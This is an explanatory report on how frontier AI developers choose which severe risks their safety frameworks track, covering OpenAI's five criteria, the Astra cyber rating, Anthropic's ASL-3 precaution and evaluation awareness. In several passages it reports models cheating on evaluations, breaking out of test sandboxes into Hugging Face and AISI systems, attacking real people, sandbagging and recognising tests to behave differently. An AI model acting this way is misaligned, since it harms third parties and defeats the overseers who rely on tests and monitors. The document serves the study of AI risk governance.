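# Prioritising hard-to-quantify risks in frontier AI development under uncertainty

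## How developers choose which risks to track

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test these models before release for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does when a model becomes dangerous enough.

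No framework covers everything that could go wrong. Models can assist fraud, spread falsehoods or encourage unhealthy dependence, and developers acknowledge many such problems without letting them delay a release. A tracked risk is one that a developer assesses for each major model and that can delay or block the model's release. A deprioritised risk is one that the developer recognises but that cannot by itself delay or block a release, whatever else the developer does about it. Choosing which risks to track is most difficult when they are hard to quantify, meaning that nobody can estimate within useful bounds how likely the harm is, how large it would be, or how closely it depends on what a model can do. This section starts with OpenAI's framework because OpenAI has written down its selection rule as five criteria.

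### From threat model to release decision

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI starts work on a risk with a threat model, an account of who or what would cause the harm and how. It currently does this for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including research on itself). It then uses each threat model to derive capability thresholds, which are descriptions of the abilities that call for stronger safeguards. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one at the "Critical" threshold opens a new kind of route without a ready precedent. In biology, for example, High means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new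 one.

OpenAI next runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a threshold may be near. The biological tests prompt the model for sensitive information across five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release of the agent. If the automated results are inconclusive, the company can commission slower work such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because they want to know what a determined adversary could get out of it. Even so, OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

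The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group needs a second report on safeguards, covering how the harm could occur in the planned deployment, the protections against each route to harm, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. A model at High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, while one at Critical must also have them during development, even if the company never intends to release it.

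In August 2026, OpenAI's framework slowed down a major model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model called Astra. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do this, but the possibility was enough for it to pause any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

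The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out before the episode that the company had not yet worked out what those would be. OpenAI was still defining some of them in the weeks after it had a model that might need them.

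### Whether the 2025 criteria still apply

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it would "evolve" the framework. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Both accounts attribute the change to the findings about Astra and to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

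OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by early December 2026. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Its *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its posts from October 7 to November 9. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a November 17 release, still groups its dangerous-capability tests under the three areas chosen in April 2025. According to the card's ratings, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models reach Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and only GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High for self-improvement.

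The five criteria therefore formally remain in force. The August announcement does not mention them, covering instead monitoring, security, and alignment, meaning work to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It is unclear whether the criteria will survive the revision. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update.

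### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all of the following conditions, which the company based in part on an earlier framework from Meta.

1. Plausible. Someone can identify a causal pathway, enabled by frontier AI, that leads to a severe harm.
2. Measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt capability evaluations whose results "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
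3. Severe. The capability area contains a plausible threat model that would produce severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new. Nobody can currently bring about the outcome "as described" with existing tools and resources but without frontier AI. The description includes the scale, the cost and the kind of actor, and OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline.
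5. Instantaneous or irremediable. Once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

A very old kind of harm can count as net new, because the definition depends on scale, cost and actor. Terrorists have used chemical weapons before, but the harm would still count as net new if a model made such weapons available to many more people. A harm only has to meet one half of the last criterion, so a slow harm meets it if nobody could reverse the damage. The "plausible" and "severe" criteria overlap a good deal, since both require a credible account of how severe harm could occur.

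Measurability describes the state of the developer's tests, whereas the other criteria describe the harm and how it would come about. A risk can therefore fail the measurability criterion without being any smaller or less likely. Uncertainty about how to test for a risk counts against tracking it, but once OpenAI tracks a risk, uncertainty counts in favour of caution. In the Astra case, "cannot rule out" was enough to pause work.

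OpenAI uses judgement in applying its criteria. It describes the choice as a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research, outside experts and government, and it "may decide" to monitor an area where it finds a real risk of severe harm. It tracks self-improvement, for example, because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to follow and its consequences hard to predict. The company can test whether a model does the work of a research engineer, but it is much less clear how closely the result corresponds to the chance of thousands of deaths. OpenAI could have excluded self-improvement under a strict reading of the measurability criterion.

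### Tracked and Research Categories

OpenAI calls the capabilities that meet the criteria Tracked Categories. In the announcement that accompanied the framework, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it described them as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Capabilities that do not meet the criteria, but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, may become Research Categories. There are five of these:

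- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a cyberattack;
- sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests than in real use, so that the tests mislead;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, or surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources while resisting shutdown;
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code;
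- nuclear and radiological threats.

For these areas, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better measurement, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes. OpenAI sets no dates for the reviews and does not specify how much evidence it would need to make a Research Category a Tracked one.

OpenAI's research list includes two kinds of risk. Some are there because the company does not yet know how to measure them, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Their severity is not in dispute, but OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material and specialised equipment remain serious physical barriers. Other risks, such as sandbagging, may not cause severe harm directly but could defeat the tests and safeguards that the Tracked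 Categories depend on.

Those enabling risks can affect a release, but only indirectly. If a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI plans to address the risk of the model undermining its safeguards by requiring protections that also withstand that behaviour. Without such a rating, the behaviour triggers no comparable response.

In practice, OpenAI may already be acting on risks that it does not formally track. After the August incidents, it began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while it gathered such evidence. Its stated concerns included deception and unauthorised access, neither of which is a Tracked Category. These concerns helped to slow development, although OpenAI had not formally added them to the list under the five criteria.

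### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind choose

Neither of OpenAI's two closest competitors has used the same five-part test. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. It said cyber operations needed investigation but set no formal threshold for them. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it makes a broader argument about the danger from its models.

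In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities a model would need to follow each one. It calls these "critical capability levels". By September 2025 they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, AI research and harmful manipulation, and the framework also included an exploratory approach to models that might resist human control.

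All three companies set formal thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research, but they disagreed about cyberattack, nuclear weapons and manipulation. Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI had taken persuasion off its list. Anthropic treated nuclear weapons together with biological ones, while OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a research category. The companies have similar models and access to much the same experts, so their lists would probably match more closely if the facts about a risk settled whether it belonged on the list.

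OpenAI uses two lists of risks, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The second list covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyber offence and weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

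### Five treatments of a risk

To call a risk "tracked" or "not tracked" hides a good deal, because developers handle the risks they do not track in several ways.

| Treatment | What the developer does | Effect on a release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can block a release | Evaluates each major model against a threshold | Release waits for adequate safeguards | Cyberattack at OpenAI |
| Monitored with an early threshold | Tests for a lower level of ability, which starts closer assessment | None at the lower level | Google DeepMind's early thresholds |
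| Researched | Develops threat models and tests | None by itself | Nuclear threats at OpenAI |
| Left to product policy | Writes rules for use and investigates breaches | None through the framework | Persuasion at OpenAI |
| Dropped | Nothing specific to the risk | None | Developers rarely announce one |

These approaches differ in practice when the evidence gets worse. With an early threshold, a rising test score triggers a response the developer has already agreed to. A research programme may produce the same score, but someone then has to decide that it matters. Product policy is based mostly on observed misuse, so a developer relying on it tends to notice a problem after people have begun to use the model.

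The boundaries are not always clear. The High threshold for self-improvement belongs to a Tracked Category, but the only specific measure OpenAI attaches to it is tighter security. The company describes it as a milestone by which preparations for Critical should be well advanced, which makes it much like an early threshold.

A developer can stop testing for a risk and still address it through product policy. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop specifically evaluating persuasive ability, on which its recent models had reached "medium" risk. OpenAI kept its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. Giving up a test that fed into release decisions is a real loss, but a smaller one than abandoning the subject.

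### The argument for a short list

Why keep the list of tracked risks short? No developer sets out the case in full. Reconstructed from the criteria and from the reasons OpenAI gives for them, it runs roughly like this:

Premise 1: A developer's attention is limited.

Premise 2: The most severe risks deserve most of that attention.

Premise 3: A rule for holding back a release needs a test that shows when it applies.

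Premise 4: Harms that would exist anyway are not the developer's to prevent.

Conclusion: Only risks that are severe, testable and new should be able to block a release.

The premise that attention is limited has the best support. Laboratory studies and expert probing take time, and OpenAI was releasing models more often than before when it wrote the 2025 framework. It gave a more concrete estimate of the burden in August 2026, when it estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run a model) being monitored. Still, limited attention only shows that a developer must ration its most intensive scrutiny. "Choosing between risks when probabilities are unknown" discusses how to divide that effort, and "Keeping track of a risk that has been set aside" discusses whether less intensive forms of attention could cover the rest.

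OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. A high bar is sensible if harms arrive as separate large events, but less obviously right for harms that are individually small and large in total, a problem that "Harms below a severity threshold" examines. The requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable raises a related difficulty, because it relies on society noticing and correcting slower damage.

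Requiring a test is convenient, but it also matters because a rule without one leaves the decision to whoever argues most persuasively at the time, often under commercial pressure to release. A release rule could still rest on something weaker than a precise capability evaluation, and "Risks that are hard to measure" considers what that might be.

The claim about harms that exist anyway is partly moral and partly a matter of definition. It depends on which year's tools are the baseline and whether that baseline includes other companies' models. "Risks that are not new" deals with both.

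Even if all four premises are true, they do not determine how a developer should combine the criteria. Severity, novelty and measurability might each be a good reason to give a risk more weight, and a developer could score risks on all of them and track those with the highest totals. OpenAI instead tracks a risk only if it meets every criterion.

### What it costs to require all five

When a risk must meet all five criteria to be tracked, occasional errors in judging each one can combine to exclude many risks that belong on the list. Suppose a risk truly meets all five, but assessors wrongly judge each criterion unmet 10% of the time, independently of the others. The risk passes all five with probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the assessors leave it out about 41% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, they would have to be wrong about each criterion only around 2% of the time.

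Requiring all five criteria does help keep unqualified risks off the list. If assessors also wrongly judge an unmet criterion to be met 10% of the time, a risk that fails one criterion gets onto the list only about 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9^4). A developer more worried about missing risks could require only four of the five. A fully qualified risk would then stay off the list only 8% of the time, but a risk that fails one criterion would get on 69% of the time, making the list longer. Which rule is better depends on how bad it is to miss a severe risk compared with spending scarce effort on a lesser one.

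The 10% error rate is an assumption, and nobody appears to have measured the real rate. Independence is also doubtful, because "plausible" and "severe" both rest on the threat model, so an assessor who overlooks a route to harm will probably get both wrong. Such overlap lowers the omission rate, which would be 10% if all five errors always coincided and 50% if they never did. OpenAI reviews its categories from time to time, so an omission need not be permanent, although the same people using the same threat models may well repeat it.

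The calculation counts only assessors' mistakes. It omits risks that they judge correctly but still exclude because nobody has a test for the harm, even though it is plausible, severe and new. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is close to an example of this, and more accurate assessment would not change the result.

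## Risks that are hard to measure

At OpenAI, a model's ability to help build a nuclear weapon cannot by itself hold up a release, partly because the company has no adequate test for it. Whether that is a good reason depends on why the test is missing. More money and time would produce some missing tests, but others may never be possible.

### Why a good test may not exist

Most of the severe harms in safety frameworks have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability by counting past cases, the way insurers do with car accidents. A short record without a disaster does not help much either. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 63% a year, three years would pass without one about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The third year's models would also be more capable than the first year's, which makes the early years a poor guide. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that developers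 may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

Developers therefore test for abilities that could lead to the harm. OpenAI aims for tests with high precision and high recall, which raise few false alarms and miss few dangerous models. This is hard in biology. Anthropic (2026) explained when it rewrote its policy in February that its models now pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, because a model that answers difficult questions about viruses may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. OpenAI's evidence on chemical weapons is even less direct, because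 the company prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for both kinds of weapon.

Scores can also mislead because models cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has caught models cheating on its capability evaluations, and it treats the cases it detected as a lower bound. In one cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

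Some harms have so many causes that the model's share is difficult to isolate. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has this problem because it depends partly on whether AI has sped up progress, which also depends on how many researchers a company employs and how much computing power they have. Manipulation raises a similar problem, discussed in "Persuasion and manipulation as a disputed case".

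Deliberate misuse is also hard to measure, because attackers adapt. They find new ways around a model's refusals and build better tools for using it, so a reassuring test result may not last. In OpenAI's pre-release tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that used jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat refusals), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against the jailbreaks in OpenAI's collection, but attackers will try others.

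The risk that a model could help someone build nuclear weapons is hard to measure because much of the information testers need to recognise useful help is classified. OpenAI tests whether its models refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, but refusal rates reveal little about how much a model could help someone who got past that safeguard. In principle, a government laboratory could run the missing tests and tell OpenAI only the result, so secrecy limits OpenAI's own testing more than testing in general. If evidence of a dangerous ability emerges, OpenAI plans to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

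Few people seem to regard the nuclear decision as OpenAI's worst. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticised much of the 2025 revision but could "live with" this change. He considers biological weapons by far the biggest threat of the group. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction, and the weapons thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons but do not mention nuclear ones.

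Testing a model can be dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took action against real people during one of AISI's cyber evaluations. AISI had given its agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October.

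### "Low" and "not measured"

Measuring a risk and finding it low is very different from not measuring it, although a summary could describe both as "no evidence of severe risk". A low result is informative only if the test would probably have given a different result for a dangerous model. During AISI's pause, for example, nobody was running its riskiest cyber tests, so they could not have produced alarming results even if a model had been dangerous.

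Many cases fall between the two. Anthropic calls its position on biological risk a "zone of ambiguity" because its many tests support neither a confident "low" nor a confident "high". Evidence on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is incomplete in another way. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, reports that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted but that AISI had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. Testers have looked for spontaneous sandbagging without finding it, but how reassuring this is depends on how well they can detect it.

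A low result needs rechecking when models improve, an ambiguous one needs a better test or a precaution, and an unmeasured risk needs someone to start work on it. "Keeping track of a risk that has been set aside" describes guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, on documenting unmeasured risks.

### The case for requiring a test

Suppose a developer promised to hold back any model that was "too autonomous", without explaining how it would measure autonomy. It could reach different decisions about two very similar models. Outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken its promise, and a manager facing a launch date could always argue that the latest model was not quite autonomous enough to hold back. If the developer chose a test and a worrying score in advance, its decisions would be more consistent, outsiders could more easily show a broken promise, and the manager's argument would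 be harder to make.

Anthropic's recent experience gives the argument some support. Its 2026 policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold and mostly avoids prescribing tests. Anthropic concedes that this creates a problem, because developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

But tests remove less discretion than their defenders might hope. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can consider all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, not just the scores. Anthropic found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had expected. The argument for measurability is a convincing reason to agree in advance what evidence will count, but it doesn't show that only capability evaluations are good enough.

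The lack of a test also does not reduce the danger. A developer that refuses to track a severe and plausible risk because it has no way to test for it is treating ignorance much as it would treat evidence that the risk is low.

The criterion also gives OpenAI an incentive not to build tests for hard-to-measure risks. If it built a reliable test for autonomous replication, the risk might qualify for tracking, and later releases might have to wait for safeguards. The test could go unbuilt even without bad faith, because a team with a limited budget may always find other work more urgent, and nothing in the criteria encourages it to build the test.

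### Have research categories produced the missing tests?

OpenAI answers both objections by promising work on its Research Categories. If that work regularly led OpenAI to move risks onto its tracked list, the lack of a test would only be a temporary reason to set a risk aside.

The results so far are mixed. Nineteen months after creating the list, OpenAI still had the same three Tracked Categories. Useful tests have appeared, but not always because of the list. RepliBench, a new set of tests for autonomous replication, was already out when Mowshowitz reviewed the framework shortly after its release. He thought the results showed models getting close to that ability. In December 2025, AISI published a study comparing ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

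OpenAI built some relevant tests in 2026, after one of its unreleased models and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. It added decoys to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also tested whether a model would try to get around an automatic reviewer that had just refused it permission to do something, and Astra made no attempt to.

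Both tests are relevant to "undermining safeguards", a Research Category, and OpenAI had them ready by September 1. This suggests that, for at least some of these risks, low priority held back measurement as much as scientific difficulty did. Nuclear weapons are different, because making them a higher priority would not give the company access to classified information.

The promise of research is a fairly weak reply to the worry about incentives because it has no committed budget or deadline. OpenAI could strengthen it by setting a date by which it will either have a test or adopt a cautious assumption. It already has a similar fallback for sandbagging, since one of its planned responses if it finds that a model sandbags is to use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

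Other forms of evidence could support a release decision. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but those safeguards would not yet be compulsory. A fairly rough test is enough for this early threshold because a false alarm does little harm.

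A developer can also make a structured argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misaligned models in high-stakes settings on eight claims rather than one score, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Critics can challenge each claim separately, which is an advantage over a general assurance. But the claims rely heavily on terms like "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and Anthropic itself decides whether the argument succeeds. The section "What developers must report" covers what happened when the evaluation group METR reviewed it.

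### Harms that nobody can spell out

Something like OpenAI's plausibility criterion seems unavoidable. People can imagine an unlimited number of catastrophes, and without a causal pathway to the harm, a developer would not know which ability to test for or which safeguard to build. The criterion's wording sets no minimum probability, but in practice OpenAI wants a fairly detailed account of how the harm would occur. It moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the research list because the threat models for both were not yet mature enough.

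Mowshowitz thinks that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially when the danger is a model acting autonomously. A sufficiently capable system may find a route nobody has listed. He also objected to the removal of "unknown unknowns", a separate risk category in the first version of OpenAI's framework. By his account, OpenAI now revises the framework once unknown dangers become known, whereas the old category was meant to prepare for them beforehand.

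Part of this objection is hard to put into practice. Mowshowitz scored an earlier model, GPT-4-Turbo, at about 2.2 for unknown unknowns, on a scale where 1 is low and 4 is critical. It is hard to say what evidence would have raised that score to 3, or what a developer should have done in response, and a rule that can block a release needs to specify both.

His objection is much stronger when applied to safeguards. A developer can isolate its test environments, restrict network access, monitor its agents and widen access gradually without predicting exactly what might go wrong. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the value of such general precautions. OpenAI had foreseen the broad danger and warned in its 2025 framework about models that could bypass sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other systems), but Fortune (2026) reported that the company learned of the break-in only a week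 after it happened. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but it evidently had not applied them to the evaluation in which the break-in occurred.

### Two defaults for missing evidence

When tests leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer needs a default assumption. It can assume the model has not crossed the threshold until evidence shows otherwise, or that it has until evidence rules this out.

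The first default avoids imposing costly safeguards on harmless models, and it works reasonably well if tests are quick and reliable. If tests are slow, people use the model without the safeguards while testing continues. The first default also worsens the incentive problem described above, because a developer with poor tests will rarely find that a threshold has been crossed. The second default reverses that incentive, because a developer that is uncertain must apply the safeguards unless it produces better evidence.

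Anthropic moved towards the second default in October 2024. Until then it had relied on evaluations specified in advance, with a safety buffer between current models and the danger level. It replaced them by requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, partly because predefined tests might miss emerging risks. It also admitted that the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

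OpenAI's framework has elements of both. If automated results stay below the scores chosen in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached High or Critical and recommend no further action. But if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards before it makes a formal finding.

The "crossed until ruled out" default cannot apply to every conceivable harm, because nobody can prove that a model is safe in all respects. It requires a defined threshold and some sign that the model may be near it. Research Categories have no thresholds, so developers have nothing to rule out. Even a cautious default protects people only from risks that the developer has already decided to track.

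### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic applied this default to a major release, Claude Opus 4, for the first time. Its policy then grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had used ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous weapons requests and guarding against opportunistic theft of the model. ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic explained at the release that it had to use the higher level unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

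Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that the model was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks. Some of the outside experts who tested it also found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic added that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold, so doubt is likely to be greatest when a decision matters most. In an interview quoted in Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

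The precaution appears to have been manageable. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the announcement, the new restrictions narrowly targeted weapons and did not make the model refuse much more in general. Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable and said the requirement had pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In February 2026, nine months after the release, it still considered the evidence on biological risk ambiguous, so a company waiting for proof that the threshold had been crossed might have gone all that time without the safeguards.

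Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. But it acted without a finding, and it acknowledged that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

It also left the model's official status unclear. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that the company was treating as if it had. The answer could affect other promises, because Anthropic had committed in 2023 to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Before the release, however, it had dropped its commitment to define each level's evaluations ahead of time. A developer using provisional ratings should probably state which of its other obligations they trigger.

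### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a similar decision on August 6, 2026, after a few days of unexpectedly strong results from Astra. That night it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. Work on the model had to move into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools. Monitors read the model's written reasoning and could trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity.

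Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate work led by experts, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user's account to full control. OpenAI designated the model Critical on September 1, after 26 days of doubt.

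OpenAI could settle the question quickly because cyber tests can closely resemble the harm itself. An attack on a real browser either works or fails, and a tester can see the result without hurting anyone. Biology has no equally safe and direct test, which helps explain why Anthropic's doubt lasted at least nine months. A precaution is less of a burden when the uncertainty behind it will soon end. "Choosing between risks when probabilities are unknown" considers how much a developer should be willing to give up to get better evidence.

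If OpenAI had waited for a positive finding, Astra's development could have continued for more than three weeks without the stricter controls. This precaution did not cause all of the delay. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. When OpenAI finally called the model Critical, it announced in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. A cautious default affects when protections begin, but it does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will check whether they are adequate.

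### Starting with the risk that is easiest to assess

Developers can also respond to measurement problems by choosing what to examine first. Anthropic's 2026 policy covers AI systems that could dramatically accelerate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only whether systems could accelerate AI research. One reason is that AI research is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields, and it probably also suits the current strengths of AI systems. Anthropic also cites the danger that faster AI research could make all the other threats arrive sooner.

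Anthropic keeps the wider threat in its policy and uses ease of assessment to decide where to begin, which is a sensible way to use tractability. But the first field may become the only one it assesses, particularly as it gives no date for starting on the others.

Even the tractable field turned out to be difficult. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, and automation must plausibly account for much of the increase. For example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only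 made up for a slowdown elsewhere. It noted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a securities filing of November 10, Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but they show that the decision rested on a forecast.

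Relying on a forecast may be better than waiting for a measurement. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement requires a new generation of models to arrive in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, or about four weeks, and this pace to continue for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Mowshowitz calculated that by the time anyone could confirm it, at least three more generations would have appeared.

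### When a model recognises the test

A further problem with testing how a model behaves, rather than what it can do, is that the model may suspect it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), warned that many of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

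The model might consider the possibility that it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not show how often its behaviour changed. Anthropic's own audit gives more direct evidence. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse.

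Passing a safety test may provide little reassurance if dangerous models can usually recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, that a test catches 80% of dangerous models, and that safe models always pass. A pass then lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 96% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches only about 3% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to 9.7%.

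That is a worst case, and repeating the test could help. If the model failed to recognise the test in a random 4% of runs, 50 independent runs would bring the chance of catching it back to about 80%. But the unsuspicious runs may not be random. A model may be least suspicious in dull situations that offer little opportunity to do harm, and those would reveal little about how it behaves when the stakes are high.

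The uncertainty already affects how experts interpret test results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests based on the July incident, but disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the tests explains the improvement. Only better training would suggest that the models also behave better in ordinary use.

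Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recreated the evaluation in which the model had attacked real people. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

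Capability evaluations are less exposed to this problem, because testers want the model to do its best and it can still try to when it recognises the test. They become unreliable if the model deliberately underperforms. In the work that CMS summarised, AISI found this behaviour only in models prompted to underperform, and those models were less capable than the ones developers are testing now.

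## Risks that are not new

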